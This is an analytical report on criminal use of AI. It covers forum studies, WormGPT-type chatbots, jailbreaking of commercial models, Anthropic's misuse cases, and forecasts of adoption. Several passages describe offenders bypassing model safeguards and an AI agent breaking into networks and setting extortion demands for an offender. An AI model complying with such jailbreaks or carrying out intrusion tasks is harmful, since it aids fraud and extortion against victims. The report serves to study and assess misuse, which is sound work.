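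Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums that anyone can join. They searched it for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 sampled across different topics, and 2,603 that a language model had selected as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions to get to know the communities.

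The researchers closely analysed about 3 per cent of the AI-related threads, so they could easily have missed a rare but important post. Press accounts made the study sound much bigger than it was. The University of Strathclyde announced that the researchers reached their findings "after analysing 100 million posts", and the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* gives the same figure. That figure is the size of the whole archive, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

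How Hughes and colleagues selected threads also affected what they found. The threads that the language model chose were longer and more detailed, but the researchers warn that these alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. They had asked the model to look for discussions of coding, so it missed other, more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. Dupont and colleagues had no random sample to compare with their search results, so their study could have missed some uses in a similar way.

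### WormGPT and its imitators

From 2023, sellers on many forums advertised chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. The best known was WormGPT. According to BlackoutX, the forum member who doubted that AI could write good malware, WormGPT just passed customers' requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak (wording that bypasses a model's safety rules). BlackoutX added that WormGPT's author left HackForums after Krebs on Security identified them.

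Many imitators followed, but few attracted much attention. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products mentioned in 50 conversations. WormGPT came up in 13 conversations, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight, while 21 products came up only once or twice. Some mentions were warnings. When someone promoted a chatbot called Nytheon AI, another member asked which model it used, and pointed out that the advert spelled the name two ways and that the website was down.

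Hughes and colleagues found that most posts about these chatbots asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had used the chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. In 2024, people claiming to be the developers of one such chatbot complained about its press coverage and admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. Interest in these products had begun to fall early that year, and forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead.

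The researchers think that forum members talked about criminal chatbots partly as a hobby, much like installing hacking software for show. Members enjoyed experimenting together and reading what the chatbots would write. Many also wanted to learn from other people, and a chatbot could not replace that.

However, some products had many more users than the forum discussions suggested. WormGPT never appeared in more than about 25 threads at a time in Hughes and colleagues' data, but *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a breach in 2026 exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. Some may have been researchers or people who tried it once. The original author had left, so the 2026 WormGPT may also have been a different product with the same name.

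The trade has not disappeared. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) describes an uncensored chatbot that investigators identified on the dark web in 2025. *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (CNews, December 2026) reports that sellers were passing off ordinary models to beginners as hacking software, typically charging $20 to $50 for a subscription.

### Coding help for people who could already code

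Forum members had more success with ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. One spent an hour trying about ten ready-made scripts to download and list emails, then got a working script from ChatGPT on the first attempt. Most of the successes members described involved their lawful jobs or hobbies. Even when they wanted software for a crime, the AI usually helped with programming that any business might need.

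Members who could already program knew how to divide a project into small tasks for a chatbot and spot mistakes in its code. Beginners often couldn't work out what had gone wrong or how to ask the chatbot to fix it. They also had less need for AI-written code, because the forums were full of ready-made scripts, which sellers often gave away once the scripts became less effective. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with AI, another joked that a security analyst could finish analysing the result in an hour and go home.

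Both studies found more promising uses in fraud than in malware. In the forums Dupont and colleagues studied, members discussed chatbots that could coach a fraudster before a call or suggest arguments to scam call-centre staff during one. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or substantially improve malware.

Posts about time saved are weak evidence of how much AI helped, because people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed up their work but took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools have improved since then, but forum members' estimates are still less reliable than measurements.

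### Spam, bots and romance fraud

Hughes and colleagues found the clearest uptake of AI in schemes that earn very little from each page, account or conversation. These schemes already relied on automation, and mediocre writing was often good enough. In search-engine spam, for example, people publish large numbers of web pages, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from the adverts.

From 2024, members complained that this income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading Google's AI summaries without visiting any website. Members responded by using AI to produce even more pages, and some also generated e-books on popular subjects. These schemes typically earned a few hundred dollars a week at most and still involved a lot of editing, copying and pasting.

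Forum members also used AI to make social media bots look more human, which made them harder for platforms to detect. Some then tried to influence chatbots by planting material that the chatbots might use as sources. One member claimed to own more than 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot used on one subject, but said this had not yet brought any extra visitors.

Some forum members who committed romance fraud or sold sexual chat under false identities used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to be more convincing to a smaller number. In early 2025, one seller described answering messages with a cloned voice and saving live deepfake calls for the few customers who demanded more proof. This seller seems to have been unusual, since most members who tried to make money this way failed or earned little.

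AI also made these markets more crowded. Members reported that customers had become suspicious of automated conversations and that some now preferred to talk openly to a chatbot. In an early sign of saturation, a member in 2025 advised someone who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more.

### Two possible futures for the business

Hughes and colleagues use two scenarios to judge how far AI might change cybercrime. In the first, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a Japanese science-fiction series, one person can buy or run a largely automated criminal operation. Software does most of the work of a gang's staff, but people still have to repair the software and respond when the police or a technology company interferes. As more operators automate, they compete harder for the same customers, servers and infected computers.

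The second scenario, "vibercrime", is named after vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in plain language and AI writes it. In this scenario, AI gives skilled programmers modest help, partly offset by the work of checking for its mistakes. More beginners enter the trade, but they sell fragile tools they do not understand, and the main ways of making money stay the same.

The forums showed elements of both vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex. Coding assistants had become ordinary office tools, while some spam and bot operators were moving towards large-scale automation. But the researchers found almost no discussion of AI agents that could run booters, manage infected computers or cash out. AI would have to take over these tedious jobs before one person could replace a gang.

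The scenarios are useful for sorting evidence, but they overlap. Hughes and colleagues write that vibercrime would leave the business largely unchanged, but also that it could drastically reduce the staff needed to start and expand a criminal enterprise. One person doing the work of ten would fit either description. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many people worked on an operation and what each of them did. Forum posts rarely include this information.

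### Whether safeguards slow offenders down

AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests and ban customers who misuse them. From late 2024, Hughes and colleagues saw growing frustration among people trying to get round these safeguards. Working jailbreaks became hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Jailbreaks became more elaborate in the first half of 2026, which the researchers take as a sign that the safeguards were still having an effect.

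Dupont and colleagues found more discussion of how to get round safeguards (12.8 per cent of the passages they coded) than of how best to use commercial models for crime (8.8 per cent). Safeguards that can be bypassed may still make fraud unprofitable. A hobbyist may enjoy searching for a new jailbreak every week, but a person running thousands of fraudulent conversations needs a model that works every day.

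Offenders also worried about surveillance. Many believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one forum member told others to treat every conversation with a chatbot like a police interview. Such fears may discourage people from asking a model for help even when it would have answered.

Safeguards do much less against requests that look innocent. Translating a friendly message, fixing a website and writing a blog post were among the most common uses on the forums, and there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse such requests. The evidence that safeguards work therefore mainly concerns openly criminal requests. It shows that safeguards delay and annoy offenders, but not how many crimes they prevent.

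Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken safeguards further. Their developers cannot monitor or ban someone who uses a downloaded copy, and a jailbreak that works on that copy keeps working. But in 2025 these models had drawbacks. A member of XSS wrote that a model on a home computer would never offer even 1 per cent of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. Hughes and colleagues also found that members considered such models slower and less useful.

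By 2026, offenders no longer needed a powerful computer of their own to use open-weight models. Pogorelec describes research by the security firm Bitsight, which followed 16 forums from February to August. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied. One reseller offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads). The official price was $1.12.

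Commercial safeguards therefore matter most when commercial models are much better than open-weight ones. If an open-weight model is good enough for a particular fraud, refusals by a stronger commercial model will not prevent it. Bitsight also found that talk about jailbreaking grew by roughly three-quarters in the same period, which suggests that many forum members still thought commercial models were worth jailbreaking.

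### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, by which time AI coding tools were much stronger. Their total had reached about 98,000 threads in the first three years, to December 2025, and then rose by about 77,000 to 175,290. Threads were added much faster than before, although more complete collection of older threads may account for some of the increase.

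Forum members began to adopt Claude for coding in large numbers in January, at about the same time as lawful businesses. Most still used it for general programming, and beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Others finished a program with AI but found no way to make money from it. Prices for software work were falling as more people became able to produce software quickly, and some members supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs.

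This part of the study uses a narrower sample. The researchers read 575 threads closely, and a language model had selected 548 of them. They had warned that this method exaggerates the importance of coding, so it may do so here. But the number of threads mentioning Claude, which was counted separately, also rose rapidly in early 2026.

AI agents had also become more common, mostly for tedious administration and for running bots. This is a small step towards the Stand-Alone Complex, because a lack of people willing to do dull work had limited many criminal services.

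Bitsight found more ambitious uses, some on restricted forums. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool called MONST3R-AI. It runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's AI model at the account holder's expense. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight could not verify this. Another forum member showed an AI agent finding a software flaw and drafting a plan to exploit it. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible example of this kind in their earlier data.

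Offenders have also made more offers to employ or work with AI specialists since January 2026, according to Sophos' *AI in the underground*. Some of these offers came from people who already recruited programmers and fraudsters. Sophos nonetheless thought that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. Some sellers promoted established products as AI-enabled. One advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that intruders often misuse, with an improved interface, new ways to automate tasks and a connection to Claude.

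*Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos found some forum members worried about losing work to AI. Sophos itself mentions malware development and scripting as services at risk. Some members were sceptical when Anthropic announced in April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled researchers. They could not use the model, so their doubts are weak evidence about its abilities.

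Security firms' counts can make this activity look much larger. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits, but none of the 11 AI topics that Hughes and colleagues tracked until December 2025 exceeded 100 threads in a month. Flashpoint may have counted individual messages, including repeated adverts, and covered many more places. Neither figure measures how many people used AI to commit a crime.

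### What silence on the forums can show

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. Hughes and colleagues found no sign that AI had fundamentally changed the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. Both conclusions rest partly on what was missing from forum posts, and successful offenders have good reasons to keep quiet.

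Silence on forums about large gains from AI is much stronger evidence against widespread gains than against gains by a few offenders. Suppose 500 offenders had made large gains with AI, and each had a 2 per cent chance of posting something that researchers would find and recognize as a success. The chance that none of them did so would be 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. With only 50 such offenders, the chance would be 0.98^50, or 36 per cent. These calculations assume that each offender's chance of posting is independent of the others'. If successful offenders belong to the same closed groups, whole groups may keep quiet together, which makes silence weaker evidence.

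The scam compounds show that offenders can use AI regularly while forums contain little evidence of it. In late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers used ChatGPT every day and that face-swapping on video calls was routine. On the forums in CrimeBB, talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud was mostly speculation or discussion of news stories. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out organized crime and had no access to invitation-only groups, so their results do not apply to the compounds or the leading ransomware gangs. Dupont and colleagues included vetted forums, but their data end in July 2025.

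Some of the people who post on these forums are police officers and security analysts posing as members. They have to join conversations to keep their cover, which may make offenders look more curious about AI than they are. Other members use chatbots to write posts that improve their reputation.

Offenders may also have moved their conversations elsewhere. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) describes a shift to Telegram under police pressure. Bitsight found that mentions of ransomware on the 16 forums it studied fell by 49 per cent in 2026, probably in part because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Ransomware gangs listed record numbers of victims that year, so crime does not necessarily fall when forum discussion does.

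Forum discussion of a method can decline because the method works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked soon after ChatGPT appeared and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that members stopped asking for advice because the methods worked. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, but the researchers had read many complaints that those products were useless. An analyst who counted the posts without reading them could not have told which of the two had worked.

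Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI brought large gains, somebody would sell guides, tools or support, as suppliers did with Zeus, even if the first users said nothing. This is a good reply to the objection that skilled offenders keep their methods secret.

But offenders may not need a separate criminal market for AI tools. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use a lawful company's AI agent, which could already do much of the job. An offender who can get what they need from an ordinary subscription has no reason to buy it on a forum. So the lack of a market for criminal AI tools could mean that lawful ones work well for offenders.

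By 2026 the trade that Hughes and colleagues had expected had grown. They saw strong demand for AI "skills", ready-made additions that help a model with particular tasks. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes offenders trading prompts, tools and access to expand existing kinds of fraud. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports on AI attack tools sold by subscription for $8. By Hughes and colleagues' reasoning, this trade is some evidence that offenders had begun to benefit from AI.

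The evidence is weak because criminal chatbots also attracted many sellers in 2023 without helping many buyers. Subscription renewals would be more informative, since a beginner may pay once for a useless tool but is less likely to keep paying. Leaked customer records like those from WormGPT could show how many people renewed, if they include payment dates.

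## Who gains more from AI: unskilled individuals or organized groups

Researchers who read criminal forums see only what offenders choose to post, while companies that run AI models see what users ask for and can sometimes trace how they use the answers. These companies have reported the best-known examples of AI giving skills to people who had none, but they have also reported experienced offenders, and at least one government, using AI to get more done.

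### Anthropic's cases

The clearest candidate for a novice who gained a lot from AI is a ransomware seller in Britain, whom Anthropic described in August 2025. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least that January, charging $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with tools for managing victims, and $1,200 for software that hid programs from security products. Anthropic judged the malware capable but thought the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. Without AI, this person might have been able to sell only leaked code that someone else had written.

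Anthropic gives no sales figures and identifies no attack that used the seller's product. The seller would need to sell 140 of the $800 kits to take in $112,000, an affiliate's share of one median ransom in the earlier example.

Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The developer presumably used Claude to save time, whereas the British seller used it to make up for missing knowledge. We don't know which of them earned more.

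The person who used Claude to extort at least 17 organizations in a month was probably not a beginner. The offender gave Claude a written file of preferred methods and a scheme for choosing targets. Claude looked for weak points, broke into networks, sorted the stolen data and studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 received a demand in that range and one in five paid, the offender would have collected about $255,000 to $1.7 million.

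Anthropic concludes from this campaign that one operator can now match a whole team and that AI is lowering the barrier to entry. The campaign is much better evidence for the first conclusion, because the operator already had methods to write down. Jacob Klein of Anthropic was also talking about sophisticated actors in the interview that OODA Loop quotes.

North Korea's remote IT workers combine low individual skill with strong organization. They use false identities to get jobs at foreign technology companies, and their pay helps fund the country's weapons programmes. Such workers used to train for years at elite universities, which limited how many the regime could deploy. Anthropic found operators who seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet kept their jobs. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude looked like everyday work in an existing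 job. AI let these unskilled people do skilled work, but much of the benefit presumably went to the state behind them.

A single seller is enough to show that someone with little apparent skill can produce working ransomware with AI. But cases like this can't show how common such people are, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and chooses which cases to publish. It may also notice beginners more easily than experts, since a beginner asks the model for everything, while an expert who asks for help with a few small pieces of code can look like any other programmer.

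One case gives some evidence of how an organized group fares without Claude. In October 2024, Anthropic banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean group that infects software developers' computers through fake job interviews. The group had not yet sent any prompts, and it abandoned its other two accounts. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the group went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims. Losing Claude did not stop the group, though it may have used another company's model.

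A single case can also be used to support much broader claims. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) states that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, including calculating the best ransom and writing alarming ransom notes. Its example is Anthropic's August 2025 report, where the ransom details come from one extortion campaign. Lucente repeats INTERPOL's point about automated fraud, but also warns that striking individual cases are shaping policy. Lucente says this happens because police and victim data are not organized to capture the use of AI.

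### Why AI buyers earn 4.5 times as much

Comparing many operations should give better evidence than single cases. Burns Koven (2026), head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, presented such a comparison to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Chainalysis looked for cryptocurrency scams that had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models. Scams with a visible payment to one of these sellers took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

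In March 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. A footnote in its full assessment gives Chainalysis as the source, so the announcement is not independent confirmation. Chainalysis had measured revenue from cryptocurrency scams, but INTERPOL presented the figure as profit from fraud generally. The INTERPOL finding on profits that Lucente relayed therefore appears to rest on the same Chainalysis data.

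Buyers of AI could earn this much more than non-buyers even if AI did nothing for them. Suppose there are 100 scam operations, 20 large and 80 small, and each large one earns ten times as much as a small one. Half of the large operations buy AI, but only a tenth of the small ones do. The table shows the average earnings of buyers and non-buyers if AI has no effect, counting a small operation's earnings as 1.

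| | Large operations | Small operations | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI | 10 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Do not buy AI | 10 | 72 | 2.1 |

AI buyers earn 2.9 times as much as non-buyers only because more of them are large operations. If three-quarters of the large operations bought AI instead of half, the ratio would be 4.3, almost the same as Chainalysis found.

Chainalysis's other comparisons suggest that this kind of selection is a serious problem. Burns Koven testified that scams using phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. The operations that Chainalysis can see buying kits were probably already much larger than the rest.

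Chainalysis is also more likely to find a payment to an AI seller in an operation with thousands of transactions than in one with a dozen. On the other hand, Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment methods. Chainalysis counts their scams as having no link to AI, which would hide part of any real benefit from the tools.

Scams linked to AI sellers had a median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for other scams, and received an average of 35 transfers a day, compared with about four. Both ratios are close to nine, so they seem to have received more payments rather than larger ones, though this comparison is rough because one ratio uses medians and the other averages. Burns Koven takes the number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, but a larger staff would have the same effect.

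Chainalysis could reduce the selection problem by tracking the same operations before and after their first AI purchase and comparing them with operations of similar size that had not yet bought AI. The blockchain records the date of every payment, so the data may already exist. The comparison could still overstate AI's effect if operations tend to buy AI when they are about to expand for other reasons.

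Chainalysis classed 76 per cent of the scams linked to AI sellers as having both high revenue and many transfers. Large operations therefore seem to be important customers for specialized AI tools. But a person who pays for an ordinary chatbot with a bank card would not appear in the data, so we cannot tell from it how much unskilled individuals gain.

### Experiments with novices and experts

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem with a randomized experiment. The researchers recruited 40 people to break into a practice network, a job known as penetration testing. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. The AI was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each participant had eight hours, and experts scored every confirmed security problem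 by severity.

The participants with AI found more genuine problems and reached more machines, and more of them got from the public part of the network into the internal part. However, the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The same AI working alone failed to get into any internal machine, so people were still contributing something important. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it rarely refused tasks for safety reasons, so stronger models might do better alone.

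The participants with AI also strayed much more often onto machines they had no permission to test, and their attacks tended to follow similar paths. Offenders who did the same might set off more alarms, and defenders could learn which paths to watch. This would probably hurt beginners more. Yu and colleagues found that people could redirect the AI and help it get further, but to do that, a person has to notice when the AI is wasting its time.

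Twenty pairs are enough to detect a large average benefit, but too few to establish whether beginners gain more than experts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a contest in which people solved hacking puzzles with AI. Participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking skill and little experience of AI solved few puzzles.

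This is some of the best evidence that AI lowers barriers, though it also shows that "unskilled" can be misleading, since someone who cannot hack may be very good at directing an AI model. These skills were not randomly assigned, so the people who knew AI well may have had other advantages, such as programming experience. Contest participants also find out when they have solved a puzzle, while an intruder in a real network has to judge whether something the AI found is genuine and worth pursuing.

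Ordinary programming gives the opposite impression. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognize AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where developers share code. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 per cent of new code in the American projects they studied. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced developers.

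The researchers then compared each American developer's output at different times. For experienced developers, moving from no AI use to the 29 per cent average was associated with a 6.2 per cent rise in contributions. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. This explanation fits beginners' complaints on criminal forums.

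The study was observational and counted contributions without measuring their quality. Its data also end before coding agents became widespread. More importantly, early-career developers on GitHub can usually program already, and someone who can't program at all might gain far more. The GitHub results are compatible with those of the hacking contest because AI may help complete beginners a lot while adding little for people with modest skills.

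Biologists have run some of the most useful studies of novices, because they worry that AI could help an amateur make something dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and AI models working alone. Testing the models alone is useful because a novice may make worse decisions than the model would. The tasks are done on a computer, so they leave out hands-on laboratory work.

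*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested practical work in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 did not significantly change whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. Still, the result is a reason for researchers to test a whole job instead of assuming that good advice leads to success.

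A similar trial for fraud would test novices and experienced people, both with and without AI. Participants would work through a simulated offence, from finding a target to moving money out of a test account. They would all need the tools criminals can already rent, or the trial would exaggerate how much AI helps. Burns Koven describes one of them, Lighthouse, a Chinese-language service that sells website templates and other tools as "phishing for dummies". Its customers created about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days.

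### The Binance theft

Some crimes involve AI without the offender gaining anything from using it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. According to a Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

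If Segal is right, the theft is evidence that AI exposed a victim, not that it made the attackers more capable. A list of "AI-related" crimes would probably include the case either way, and it would make up most of any total of the money stolen. Anyone using such a total to estimate uplift should leave the theft out unless investigators find that the attackers also used AI.

AI tools that belong to victims could still change who commits crime. The Binance thieves seem to have needed an organized group and months of work to reach the tool, but a beginner might be able to get into a poorly protected one at another company.

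### From finding victims to avoiding arrest

Who gains more also depends on which step of an offence AI improves. The table compares an unskilled individual with an organized group at each step. These comparisons are tentative because few studies measure the steps separately.

| Step | What AI offers an unskilled individual | What AI offers an organized group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Messages in any language, but no contact lists or established accounts | Fast sorting of data that the group already owns or can buy |
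| Persuasion | Fluent writing and a convincing false voice or face | More conversations per worker |
| Intrusion | Attacks that once required training, with mistakes the user may not notice | Faster work under people who can correct the AI |
| Cashing out | Advice, but no accounts or trusted partners | Less paperwork for a laundering system that already exists |
| Avoiding arrest | Advice, but also records held by the AI company | Little that intermediaries do not already provide |

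An offender needs data about potential victims before AI can help much with finding them. Anthropic describes a member of the Russian-language forum XSS who used Claude to build profiles of people from information stolen from their computers. This offender was technically advanced and already had the stolen data. A beginner without such data can ask a chatbot which kinds of people to approach, but still has to get their telephone numbers elsewhere.

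An unskilled individual probably gains most from AI in persuasion. INTERPOL reports that offenders can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio, and in the experiment by the scam compound researchers, volunteers trusted an AI more than a trained person. These tools could help someone who writes English badly much more than they help a compound with trained staff and tested scripts. But the compound can use the same software in thousands of conversations and pass promising victims to a specialist.

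In intrusion, skilled individuals working alone may gain the most from AI. The operator who extorted 17 organizations did not need employees to search networks or read stolen files. Such people could take work away from established gangs. Beginners may also manage some intrusions, as the hacking contest suggests, but they are less able to tell when the AI has made a mistake.

Cashing out depends much more on other people. INTERPOL describes a South American group in which recruiters impersonated victims, a technician defeated fingerprint checks, and shopkeepers turned stolen credit into goods. AI might have helped the recruiters, but it could not have replaced the shopkeepers. Burns Koven identifies Chinese-language laundering networks as a dominant channel for illicit cryptocurrency. A beginner can also approach these networks, but has less money to offer than an organized group and is less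 able to detect a swindle.

Organizations are also better able to avoid arrest. INTERPOL notes that the leaders of scam centres use intermediaries and shell companies, which make them hard to identify even when police close a centre. A lone offender has no intermediaries to conceal them. Using cryptocurrency adds to the risk of being caught, because one identified payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of others. AI may help an individual make fewer mistakes, but someone who uses a commercial model also gives the company that runs it a record of the crime.

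An offence fails if any of its steps fails, so a beginner who improves greatly at some steps may still fail overall. Suppose an offence has five steps and a beginner has a 30 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 80 per cent for each of the first three steps, the overall chance becomes 0.8^3 × 0.3^2, or 4.6 per cent. The beginner is now 19 times as likely to succeed, but still fails more than 95 times in 100.

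If an organized group has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, and AI raises the first three to 95 per cent, its overall chance of success rises from 59 to 69 per cent. That is only 1.2 times as high, but the group gains ten more successes per 100 attempts, compared with about four for the beginner.

### Relative gain and total harm

Novices can gain more from AI than organized groups, relative to what each could already achieve, even when the groups cause most of the additional harm. The total added harm depends on how much each offender's capability improves, how many offenders benefit, how often they try, and how much victims lose to each successful fraud.

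We can roughly estimate the difference from earlier figures. The 50 Nigerian romance fraudsters whom Soares and Lazarus studied took about $630 each. If AI tripled the takings of 10,000 people like them, it would add $12.6 million. The average worker in the Mekong scam industry brings in about $146,000 a year, so a company with 300 staff would take almost $44 million. If AI raised that company's takings by a tenth, it would add $4.4 million, and the same increase at three such companies would add more than the 10,000 novices would.

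If AI raised the whole Mekong industry's takings by a tenth, the industry would make another $4.4 billion a year. To match that, AI would have to triple the takings of about 3.5 million novices, assuming each started at the convicts' $630. The comparison is crude, because the $630 is not an annual income and may leave out much of what the convicts stole. Even if their true takings were ten times higher, AI would have to triple the takings of about 350,000 novices to match the compounds' gain.

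This reasoning assumes that novices keep committing the same small frauds, but they would cause much more harm if AI let some of them move into more lucrative crimes. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 novices each collected one median ransom of $140,000, the total would be $14 million, more than AI would add by tripling everyone's takings from romance fraud. The British ransomware seller is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but not evidence that it is already happening on that scale.

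AI may also bring in people who would otherwise not have offended. Their gain can't be expressed as a percentage, because they start from zero crimes, but their crimes still add to victims' losses. INTERPOL expects fraud to grow substantially over the next three to five years, mainly because of AI and low barriers to entry. That forecast draws on member countries' expectations, not on a count of new offenders.

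The evidence so far suggests that organized groups and capable individuals cause most of the financial harm that AI adds. They can already complete the steps that AI helps with least, and in Daniotti and colleagues' study, experienced developers gained more from AI than beginners did. But no study has yet compared how much novices and experts earn from crime with and without AI, so this conclusion could change.

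Financial losses are also an incomplete measure of harm. INTERPOL reports a global rise in sextortion, which it thinks AI has probably encouraged by making it easy to create fake explicit images. Anyone with photographs online can become a target, including children. A demand for $50 hardly affects an estimate of financial losses, but it can terrify a teenager, and INTERPOL notes that some fraud victims have killed themselves. Unskilled offenders could do a lot of this kind of harm while earning very little. Organized groups also use sextortion. Trafficked workers have told INTERPOL that scam centres instruct them to try it when investment fraud fails.

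## How to use the record to forecast AI misuse

Forecasters can use the speed at which offenders adopted earlier tools as a baseline for AI and adjust it for whatever makes AI different. This produces a range of outcomes with rough probabilities, which is easier to check afterwards than a claim that AI will transform crime.

### Choosing something to count

A usable forecast names a group of offenders, a practice, a threshold and a date. Nobody can score a forecast like "AI will transform fraud", because people would disagree about whether it had happened. A better forecast could estimate the share of large romance-investment operations whose first-contact chat will be mostly automated in 24 months. "Large" could mean at least 100 staff, and "mostly automated" could mean that software sends more than half of the opening messages and early replies without a worker writing or approving them.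 Under this definition, an operation whose workers paste every reply from ChatGPT would not count.

The forecaster then looks for past innovations that needed similar amounts of money, maintenance and cooperation. Double extortion needed little new technology, and took about 16 months to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual maximum. Affiliate ransomware needed maintenance and trust between strangers, and took about three years from first reports to widespread use. Automated chat also needs maintenance, but a compound manager can order staff to use it. A reasonable guess is therefore that it will take 12 months to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum if adoption is fast, and 36 months if it is slow. The comparison should also include failures, such as the attempt to collect ransoms in Monero.

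Present use is harder to estimate. The best clue is that fewer than 35 per cent of Gressel and colleagues' 34 interviewees described ambitious uses of AI, but that is a share of people, not companies. The example below uses two values, 5 and 20 per cent, which fall on either side of the 16 per cent mark where the early majority begins in the adopter categories that Dupont and colleagues take from Rogers.

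### Two years of automated chat

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. On a logistic curve like the one for double extortion, the odds, or users divided by non-users, grow by the same factor every month. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes them from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise. If that takes T months, then after t months:

future odds = present odds × 81^(t/T)

With a 10-to-90 time of 36 months, the odds grow 18.7-fold in 24 months, so a present share of 20 per cent (odds of 0.25) rises to 82 per cent (odds of 4.7). With a 10-to-90 time of 12 months, the odds grow 6,561-fold over the same 24 months, and the share passes 99 per cent.

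These results are too high if some operations never automate. Such operations may have cheap captive workers, lack technicians or find that people do the work better. If they make up 40 per cent of all operations, adoption can't exceed 60 per cent. The calculation uses this ceiling as it did for double extortion, so the 10-to-90 times now measure how long adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling.

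| Present share | 10-to-90 time | Share in 24 months, no ceiling | Share in 24 months, 60 per cent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 months | 82% | 54% |
| 20% | 12 months | Over 99% | 60% |
| 5% | 36 months | 50% | 38% |
| 5% | 12 months | Over 99% | 60% |

If adoption is fast, the share of operations that are automated will reach its ceiling whatever the share is now, so a forecaster who expects fast adoption should find out which operations would never automate. A forecaster who expects slow adoption needs a better estimate of present use.

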